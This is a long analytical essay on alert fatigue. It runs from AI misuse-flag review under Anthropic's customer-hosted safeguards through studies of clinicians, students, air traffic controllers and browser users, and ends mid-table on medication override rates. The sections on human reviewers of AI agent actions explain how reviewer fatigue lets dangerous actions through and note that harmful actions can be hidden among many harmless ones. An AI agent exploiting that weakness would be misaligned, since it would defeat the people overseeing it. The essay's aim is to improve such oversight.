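Data retention produced the clearest case of customers staying away from a control that didn't fit their work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. It argued that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then deletes it will miss the pattern. For example, each request made with a stolen login may look ordinary. Many banks and other regulated companies accepted the reasoning but found the models difficult to use, because letting another company hold their data meant new contracts, notices to their own customers and internal audits.

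Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise, which the company designed with more than 100 customers and announced in September 2026. It works like this:

1. The customer stores its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen logins.
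3. When the software finds something, it sends a flag to the customer.
4. The customer's staff investigate and decide what to do. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the data.

Customers choose which of these features to turn on. Anthropic charges nothing, though the cloud company bills for storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack. Anthropic planned to make its version broadly available in the autumn, but in early December its help pages still listed general availability as upcoming.

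The arrangement gives the decision to the people best informed to make it. A bank's reviewers can look up whether an employee was running an authorised test, and they already have clearance to read confidential legal or financial material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now also staff the alert queue.

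Reviewing the flags could be a lot of work. Suppose a bank's 50,000 employees each send 20 requests a day, and the software wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. The bank would receive 100 false flags a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 17 hours, or a full working day for two people, on top of the time spent on true flags. The real number of false flags may be much lower, because the software looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's announcement gives neither a flag rate nor a precision figure, so a customer can't yet plan its staffing.

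The announcement also doesn't mention any way for customers to change how sensitive the detection is. Wells Fargo's security chief approvingly described the bank as keeping custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". If most of the flags turn out to be false, the bank's reviewers will get tired of checking them, but Anthropic will control the threshold. Customers would need at least a way to report false positives, as Google's programmers do when they click "Not useful", and some assurance that Anthropic will act on the reports.

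The arrangement also puts a company in charge of investigating misuse by its own employees, even when the victims are outsiders. Most companies will want to catch a thief using a stolen login, but they may be less eager to investigate misuse by a profitable team. The review of flags can also fail when a company acts in good faith, as may have happened at Target. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic might not notice that a customer had stopped reading its flags.

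Anthropic replies that regulated customers need their own staff to do the reviewing, and that those staff are already trained for it. Anthropic also limits the harm a neglected queue can do. The new options don't change the model's behaviour, so Fable 5.1 still blocks or diverts requests that its classifiers catch as they arrive. A bank that ignored every flag would lose its protection against slower misuse that shows up only across many sessions, which Anthropic started keeping data to find.

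## Why people stop responding: too many alerts, too few true ones, or repetition

If a bank's reviewers stop reading their misuse flags, the bank could ask Anthropic for fewer flags, more accurate ones, or ones that look different each time. The right request depends on why the reviewers stopped. They may have more flags than they have time to read (overload). They may have found that the flags are usually false and stopped trusting them (learned distrust, which researchers call the "cry-wolf" effect). Or they may have seen the same message so often that they no longer take it in (habituation).

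Each cause predicts something different about what would bring responses back.

| Cause | What should help | What should not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | Fewer alerts, even if the same share are false | A new design for the same number of alerts |
| Learned distrust | A larger share of true alerts, even if the total stays the same | Removing true and false alerts in equal proportion |
| Habituation | A rest from the alert, or a change in its appearance | Better accuracy, if the alert looks the same and appears as often |

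The causes are hard to separate in practice because the usual remedy, removing false alerts, acts on all of them. A hospital that deletes 900 false alerts gives its staff fewer alerts, a larger share of true ones and less repetition. While a control still has false alerts that can be removed without losing true ones, nobody needs to know which of these changes helped. After that, the right remedy depends on the cause. Reviewing a random half of the alerts would relieve overload, but it would leave distrust untouched and miss half the true alerts. Redesigning the message would lose no true alerts, but it would not help if people ignore the message because it is usually wrong.

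### Overload in clinic records

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test whether overload or habituation better explained alert fatigue. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The reminders are more useful for comparing the two explanations, because acceptance of the drug alerts could hardly fall further.

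Clinicians with more patients or more appointments accepted reminders at about the same rate as their colleagues. But for each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats.

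The 30% drop in acceptance may reflect limited time more than lost attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per appointment and, at an acceptance rate of 20%, would act on 0.64 of them. With 4.2 reminders and a rate of 14%, the clinician would act on 0.59. The total hardly changes, as we would expect if an appointment has time for only so many extra tests and vaccines. A clinician could read every reminder carefully and still show this pattern, but the extra reminder would produce no extra care.

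Clinicians who received more drug alerts per appointment accepted more reminders, at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug alert. If every interruption used up attention, they should have accepted fewer, so this result doesn't fit a simple overload account. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the clinicians' patients differed in some way the study didn't measure, such as how many drugs they took.

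The result on repeats also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers couldn't check a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. But repetition also causes habituation, so the result could be due to either uninformative alerts or habituation. When clinicians had declined a reminder about a patient, they declined later repeats 88% of the time. They may have stopped reading the reminders, or they may have made a decision and seen no reason to change it.

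Ancker and colleagues tested habituation more directly by following six newly launched reminders. If clinicians were habituating, acceptance should have started high and then declined. This happened only with the reminder about flu vaccines for people over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders are few and the clinicians already used a system with dozens of others, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. The researchers also cite a study that found the opposite, in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

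Earlier work on overload is mixed too. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Relief from overload could explain that drop, but so could the removal itself. If the hospital removed half the alerts and the pharmacists had been overriding all of those, the rate would fall from 93% to 86% even if they treated the remaining alerts as before.

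A chart review of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin is more convincing, because experts judged whether each override was appropriate. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

The causes are hard to separate in clinicians' own accounts. In the interviews by Newton and colleagues, some junior doctors said that the many alerts triggered by complex patients wore them out, while others said they paid closer attention to alerts about unstable patients. One said that doctors are careful after a mistake but eventually slip back into clicking through alerts, because "it hasn't happened for a long time" and the brain becomes complacent. This sounds like habituation, but the doctor's reason is that nothing has gone wrong lately, which is closer to learned distrust.

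### Learned distrust in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the share of true alarms, which is hard to do in a working clinic. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

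Psychologists call this probability matching, and it also appears outside research on alarms. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general human tendency to spread choices across uncertain options even when this lowers the total reward.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. If 25% of alarms are true, a person should answer every one when missing an emergency is more than three times as bad as answering a false alarm, and none when it is less than three times as bad. Answering a random quarter of them is worse than the better of those two policies unless missing an emergency is exactly three times as bad.

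The consequences are severe at the low precision common in security work. The table below uses the detector from the worked example at the start, which examines 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. It assumes that a reviewer matches perfectly and can't tell true alerts from false ones.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Share of alerts that are true | Harmful requests the reviewer stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
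| High | 6 | 38% | 2.3 |
| Middle | 9 | 8% | 0.7 |
| Low | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

With this reviewer, the least sensitive setting stops about three times as much harm as the middle one. Real reviewers should do better, because an alert usually contains some clue about whether it is true. Bliss and colleagues did not test rates below 25%, so applying their result at 8% or 1% is a guess. But the table shows how distrust could make a sensitive detector nearly useless even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

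Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, let 32 students check the alarms for themselves. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, and others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. One version of the aid was always right. Two others were right on 60% of trials, but one's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

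| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Failures missed by the aid | Average response time to all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid. They were also worse at telling real failures from normal readings, even though the aid caught every failure. An aid that missed four failures in five harmed performance less, because students using it watched the gauge themselves.

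The false alarms also hurt performance between alerts. The aid never missed a failure, so these students should have been able to ignore the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse than students whose aid was always right. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance (acting when an alert sounds) and reliance (getting on with other work when it doesn't). The dissertation *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016) argues that false alarms reduce compliance by lowering people's trust.

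Unlike the students in the earlier experiment, these students did not respond to alerts in proportion to the share that were true. With 56% of alerts true, they responded to 93% of the true ones and 35% of the false ones. Checking the gauge helped them tell true alerts from false ones, but it took extra time.

Dixon and colleagues note that the students who had more false alarms also had more interruptions, which weakens their comparison. The aid prone to false alarms gave 72 alerts, while the one prone to misses gave 8. Their other results suggest that the number of alerts mattered less than their accuracy. When every alert was true, students who heard 40 alerts responded about as fast as those who heard 8 (0.41 seconds against 0.37). The study detected no effect of the extra alerts, but with only eight students per group it could have missed a modest one. A group with 72 true alerts would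 have been a better comparison.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Air traffic control seems a good place to look for the same distrust at work. Software warns a controller when two aircraft are on course to pass too close, and many of the warnings are false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five control centres. It recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took and whether the aircraft came too close.

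The researchers judged 47% of the alerts false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more slow or missing responses to true ones, nor did their aircraft come too close more often. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts would teach air traffic controllers to distrust true ones, "appeared to be absent".

Chance could explain a null result from only five centres, but it still contrasts sharply with the laboratory result. About 53% of the controllers' alerts were true, close to the 56% that made Dixon's students so slow. The most likely explanation is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft, since they often acted before the alert sounded. The alert confirmed a problem they had already seen. The students had to work out a difficult gauge reading before they knew whether to believe the alert. Distrust should therefore do the most harm where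 people know little about the situation until the alert arrives. A developer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of other work is closer to the students than to the controllers.

Controllers elsewhere may face worse alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of warnings about flying too low were nuisances. The estimate relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it could count some true alerts as nuisances if controllers had started ignoring them. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007), by the same researchers, recommended changing both the software that generates the alerts and the way it presents them.

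*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a more extreme case in West African airspace. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 of them false. The system raised only about one alert a day, so overload would be unlikely to explain a failure to respond. Comparing response times there with those at the five centres would test learned distrust far better than comparing only centres where about half the alerts are true.

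### Browser warnings and repetition

By far the largest sample of how people respond to warnings comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox and counted how often users clicked through them. Warnings about malware and phishing sites came from a list that was almost always right. The browsers also warned users when they couldn't verify a site's identity. That can mean someone is intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has made a harmless mistake with the security certificate.

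| Warning | Usually true? | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware or phishing | Nearly always | About 10% | 18% to 23% |
| Unverified site identity | Often false | 33% | 70% |

In both browsers, users overrode identity warnings about three times as often as malware warnings, which were more accurate. This is what we would expect if false alarms had taught users to distrust identity warnings. But users may also have had good reason to override them, since clicking through a false warning does no harm. Chrome users also saw nearly three times as many identity warnings as malware warnings, so the two differed in frequency as well as accuracy.

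The gap between the browsers is harder to attribute to accuracy, because both warned about the same kinds of fault. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. This repetition could have made Chrome's users less attentive, but it could also have raised their click-through rate without any loss of attention. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who leaves one faulty site and visits a second one nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same decisions. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

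In Chrome, the most common certificate fault made up 56% of identity warnings. Users clicked through it 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of identity warnings. Users clicked through those 57% of the time, with about half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this difference as fatigue, but they never observed anyone's responses declining. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked the last time they visited.

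Brain imaging can measure the decline directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that. Activity fell less when the warnings changed their appearance.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended this to a working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days, rating security warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes paused at an average of 9.1 places on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The researchers mixed in new images of ordinary software throughout to distinguish habituation to the warnings from general tiredness.

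People who look less closely at a familiar warning may be recognising it faster rather than ignoring it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment with 102 students, who downloaded and ranked phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, such as permission to delete their photos. They also knew they could lose course credit for approving too many risky apps.

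The researchers randomly assigned each student to a warning that always looked the same or to one whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing. Students in both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those with the fixed warning refused 55% and those with the changing warning refused 76%.

This is the best evidence for habituation, because the two groups differed only in how the warning looked. Overload probably doesn't explain either decline, since the students saw about five warnings a day. Accuracy can't explain the gap between the groups, because about a third of the warnings were for risky permissions throughout.

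Habituation doesn't explain all of the decline. Refusals also fell by 11 points among students whose warnings kept changing. The risky apps were in fact safe, so a student who approved one saw nothing bad happen and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Others may have wanted to finish the day's task. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether people would eventually learn to ignore the changing warnings.

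### A simulated reviewer who tires

Reviewers of AI agents could face far more than five warnings a day. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a simulation to study how many of an agent's actions a person should review if each review makes the next one less reliable. In the simulation, an automated guard lets actions with a low risk score run immediately and sends the rest to the reviewer. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard scores it too low or the reviewer is too tired to notice it.

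Turan sets the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, with this formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th.

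Turan ran this on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. For each capacity, he looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
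| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, asking the reviewer about every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when the guard escalates only 64% of actions. The reviewer handles 125 actions when asked about all of them, 60 of them after the reviewer's reliability has fallen to its minimum, but only 80 when the guard filters them, with 15 after that point.

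Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he acknowledges that the shape of the result follows from that assumption. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let nothing through. The order of the actions also matters, because the simulated reviewer takes them in sequence and an early harmless action uses up some of the attention that a later dangerous one needs. If the guard could show the riskiest actions first, adding more at the end would never do harm in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. But an agent's actions arrive one at a time, so a guard usually can't sort them this way.

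The formula covers only overload. It counts reviews regardless of whether the alerts were true, so it predicts the same reliability after 60 false alerts as after 60 true ones. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, far above the rate in ordinary coding. A real reviewer would see mostly harmless requests and could come to distrust the alerts as well as being overloaded by them. The formula also leaves out recovery, although the students in the scanner partly recovered overnight.

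Turan also assumes too high a starting catch rate. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, below the 20% Turan assigns to an exhausted reviewer. Turan's result is a good reason to measure the real curve, but 64% is not a suitable target.

High alert volume can also be exploited deliberately, by someone who hides a harmful action among many harmless ones.

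### Which cause fits which setting

The best-supported cause varies by setting. For clinic reminders, it is overload, in the narrow sense that clinicians act on about the same number per appointment however many they see. Showing only the one or two most valuable reminders would fit that pattern. For security warnings on phones and browsers, it is habituation, because changing only the warnings' appearance preserved much of the response. Experiments support learned distrust well when people must stop and investigate each alarm, but provide little support when people are already watching what it warns about.

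Hospital staff probably stop responding to bedside alarms for all three reasons. Counts from hospital wards show that the alarms are very frequent, mostly false and much alike, so we can't use those counts to separate the reasons. Removing false alarms is still sensible, because it should help whichever reason applies.

For agent approvals, the evidence doesn't favour any one cause. Turan proposes a study that would fit the fatigue curve to real reviewers, which would replace his most important assumption with data. But a curve that falls as reviews accumulate wouldn't identify the cause, because overload and habituation would each produce such a curve, and so would distrust if most prompts are harmless.

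A study could distinguish between overload, learned distrust and habituation by randomly assigning developers to few or many approval prompts per day, a low or high share of dangerous ones, and prompts that look the same or vary. Developers would have to learn afterwards which prompts had been dangerous, because otherwise they would have no basis for trust or distrust. Each developer would then receive the same planted dangerous command. If the number of prompts affected whether developers caught the command only when the prompts looked the same, habituation would be the likely cause. If the number had an effect however the prompts looked, overload would be more likely. If developers who had seen a higher share of dangerous prompts caught the command more often at the same volume, that would point to learned distrust.

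About 750 developers would be enough to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 17% in one half of the sample to 10% in the other. Testing how the causes combine would take more people. The study should run for at least several days on the developers' own projects, so that they have something to lose and time to recover between sessions.

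## Whether overriding an alert is usually a mistake

A developer who approves a planted dangerous command has plainly made a mistake, but someone has to read the patient's records to find out whether a doctor was wrong to override a drug warning. Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions, about nine in ten by one estimate. Some people conclude that the control has failed, since a warning that nearly everyone dismisses can hardly be protecting patients. Others think the doctors are mostly right, because the software takes so little account of the individual patient that most of its warnings are poor.

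The disagreement matters because the hospital should make the warnings harder to override if the doctors are wrong, but delete them if the doctors are right.

### How a medication alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order and the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney test results against a database of rules, such as a rule that two particular drugs should not be given together. If the order breaks a rule, a warning opens, and the doctor must either change the order or override the warning. Some systems also prompt the doctor for a reason, usually from a menu with entries such as "will monitor".

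The hospitals that pioneered these systems wrote their own rules and adjusted them to their own patients. Most American hospitals now use ready-made alerts that are less tailored to local conditions. This shift followed a 2009 law that gave hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that one hospital had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides after it replaced its old system with a vendor's.

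A doctor who switches a patient from one blood thinner to another may get a mistaken warning against giving both, because the software still lists the old drug as active. At a university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, one rule about combining blood thinners produced 44% of the 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts in two years, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Doctors overrode 92% of that rule's alerts, many of which may have come from switches between drugs.

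### Override rates

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found an average of 80%. A hospital can learn little about its own alerts from either average, because rates vary widely from place to place. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 34 studies and found rates from 55% to 98%. The largest study covered 3.1 million alerts at ten American sites, where clinicians overrode 91% of them.

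Some of the spread may exist because studies don't all define an override in the same way. Two of the 34 studies appear to have used the same data, since each covers 24,849 alerts over three years at two Massachusetts sites, but one reports an override rate of 60% and the other 55%.

### Checking overrides against patients' charts

To judge whether overrides were right, researchers first write criteria for each type of alert. For example, overriding an allergy warning might be appropriate if the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, then read the patient's record and apply the criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) collected 23 studies of overrides, many of which used this method. The ranges below come from the individual results it lists, and some differ from the ranges in its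 summary.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46% to 91% | 83% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 84% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 12% to 88% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

Doctors who override allergy warnings are nearly always right. Reviewers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston checked overridden allergy warnings from intensive care, and 99 of them were for the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Ten of those came from a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The other 89 came from a reaction to a pill that combined acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, and the other drug may have caused the reaction.

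Results vary most for drug interactions, but the 0% figure is weak because Villa Zapata and colleagues counted only 15 interaction overrides in that study. In five of the eight studies with a figure, it is between 62% and 84%.

One of those five is a good test of whether heavy overriders are careless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates and reviewed eight random interaction overrides from each. Reviewers judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. Even the clinicians who overrode most often were therefore usually right, but an error rate of about one in three is hardly reassuring when the warnings concern dangerous combinations.

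High override rates are unavoidable if few alerts are relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that reviewers found only 7% of 382 alerts in an emergency department clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher overall.

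Doctors can also be right to override most alerts but wrong to override the most severe ones. Over a year at one Massachusetts academic centre, clinicians overrode 96% of ordinary high-priority interaction alerts and 87% of those for the most severe interactions. Reviewers judged 69% of a sample of the ordinary overrides appropriate, but only one of the 193 overrides of the most severe alerts.

The centre's overall figure of 45% appropriate is misleading because reviewers checked every override of the most severe alerts but only 371 of the 15,125 others. Overrides of the most severe alerts therefore made up a third of those reviewed but only about 1% of the total. If the sample was representative, about 68% of all overrides were appropriate. A hospital that looked only at this average would miss the small group of alerts that most needed attention.

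Whether an override is appropriate is a judgement that depends on the reviewers' criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, but this shows only that they apply the same criteria consistently. Some criteria accept "will monitor" as a good reason for an override. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study at a Saudi hospital, doctors gave that reason for a third of 6,551 overrides. Choosing it from a menu takes one click, but the override is safe only if someone then does the monitoring. Reviewers who don't check whether the follow-up tests were done may rate too many overrides as appropriate.

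### Harm after a wrong override

The Boston reviewers examined 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017 and judged 82% appropriate. Adverse drug events (injuries from a drug) followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The people who assessed the injuries did not know which overrides their colleagues had judged inappropriate, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

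In 52 of the 56 events, something other than the drug could have caused the injury. Of the 50 events rated serious, 36 were a change in the heart tracing that the patient may never have felt but that raises the risk of cardiac arrest. One event was life-threatening. The doctor overrode a warning about a new drug for a patient who already had an abnormal tracing, and the patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override was possibly related to the event.

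The gap was smaller at the Massachusetts centre that checked its most severe alerts. Adverse events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides (about 20 events) and 4.3% of appropriate ones (about 9). Wong and colleagues found no adverse events after 43 overrides of warnings about drug combinations that doctors should not normally prescribe, but with so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

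In both comparisons, patients suffered more harm after overrides that reviewers had judged wrong. This supports the reviewers' criteria and is evidence against the view that doctors can safely ignore these alerts altogether. The comparisons also show that most wrong overrides cause no detectable harm. A doctor could override wrongly many times before a patient was injured, which makes it hard to learn from experience which alerts to take seriously.

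### Whether the alerts help patients

If doctors are wrongly overriding useful warnings, patients whose doctors receive warnings should still do somewhat better than those whose doctors don't. For *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) looked for studies up to the end of 2024 that compared care with and without drug interaction alerts. They found only seven randomised trials and one other controlled study, with 43,413 patients in total.

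The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians would prescribe as intended, although the result was barely distinguishable from no effect. The odds of the targeted harmful interactions were 14% lower with alerts, but the true effect could plausibly range from 44% lower to 34% higher. Death rates were similar with and without alerts. These results can't rule out a useful benefit, but they show that hospitals around the world have installed a control, and asked doctors to click through it millions of times, without good evidence that it prevents injuries.

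AHRQ judges medication alerts in general more favourably, finding moderately strong evidence that they reduce prescribing and other medication errors, and weak evidence that they reduce injuries. But most of the studies compared a hospital before and after it replaced paper orders with computerised ones. Computerised orders also eliminate illegible handwriting, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the alerts. There is better evidence that improving existing alerts helps, since improved or targeted alerts reduced both errors and injuries compared with standard ones.

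A third review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, is more favourable still. It found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies and better patient outcomes in seven of the 11 that measured them. However, 89% of the non-randomised studies reported better prescribing, compared with 62% of the randomised trials, as we would expect if weaker designs exaggerate the benefit. One of the seven improvements in patient outcomes was a shorter stay in intensive care. Holbrook and colleagues also report one study in which stays were three hours shorter, a difference they call possibly irrelevant.

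In the favourable review, allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies that tested them separately, and checks for doses outside the normal range did so in six of seven. Interaction alerts did so in only five of ten. Holbrook and colleagues examined only interaction alerts, which also helps to explain why the conclusions differ. A hospital could reasonably keep its dose checks while removing many of its interaction warnings.

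### Taking away the override

Another way to stop wrong overrides is to prevent users from overriding alerts on their own. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the action or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it.

The best-known test of a hard stop took place at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested it on the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. A hard stop should therefore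 have been more worthwhile here than for almost any other drug combination.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. One group got a "nearly hard" stop, which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group kept the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

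| | Alerts | Desired responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57%) |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 (14%) |

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because its members were so sure the hard stop would work that they thought it unethical to leave any patients with the usual practice.

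The trial's early end doesn't show that the hard stop did more harm than good. If the clinicians who faced it had responded like those in the other group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the hard stop prevented about 85 additional orders. That is one treatment delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled and how badly, which the trial was too small to show.

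The trial's measure of success could not detect the problem, because a clinician giving up on a drug the patient urgently needed would count as a desired response. The researchers discovered the delays only because they were also tracking patient outcomes. Strom concluded that hospitals should test alerts like any other treatment, "because they can have side effects".

Softer alerts can have side effects too. One of the 69 studies in the favourable review tested an alert that reminded staff to stop preventive antibiotics sooner after heart surgery. Surgical wound infections then rose, although the researchers still considered the rate acceptable. Every doctor who followed the alert would have counted as a success if judged by override rate.

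At a hospital in Hokkaido, Japan, doctors who wanted to override a warning about a dangerous drug combination had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger. The hospital changed the passwords daily so that nobody could click through by habit. Doctors still went ahead in 111 cases (65%), according to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Their decisions could still have been wrong, but they can't have failed to notice the alert. The override rate was towards the low end of the range that other hospitals report, but still within it. If most overrides elsewhere came from inattention, the rate at this hospital should have been much lower than usual.

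The case for hard stops is stronger when they cover very few interactions. Experts had earlier designated the most severe interactions at the Massachusetts centre as hard stops, but the centre's new record system let clinicians override them. Enforcing the hard stops would have blocked 192 overrides that reviewers judged wrong and one they judged right. That result may be partly circular, because reviewers who start from a list of drugs that nobody should combine will rarely approve of a doctor who combines them. The Philadelphia trial is a reason for caution, because its interaction also looked like one that doctors should almost always avoid. After Penn Medicine's hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reason.

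### What an override rate leaves out

The table shows the number of wrong overrides per 100 alerts in the Boston intensive care units, calculated by multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were wrong. These figures are rough because the reviewers checked only certain kinds of alert within each type, and their sample included just 41 overrides of dose alerts and 21 of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

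| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged wrong | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
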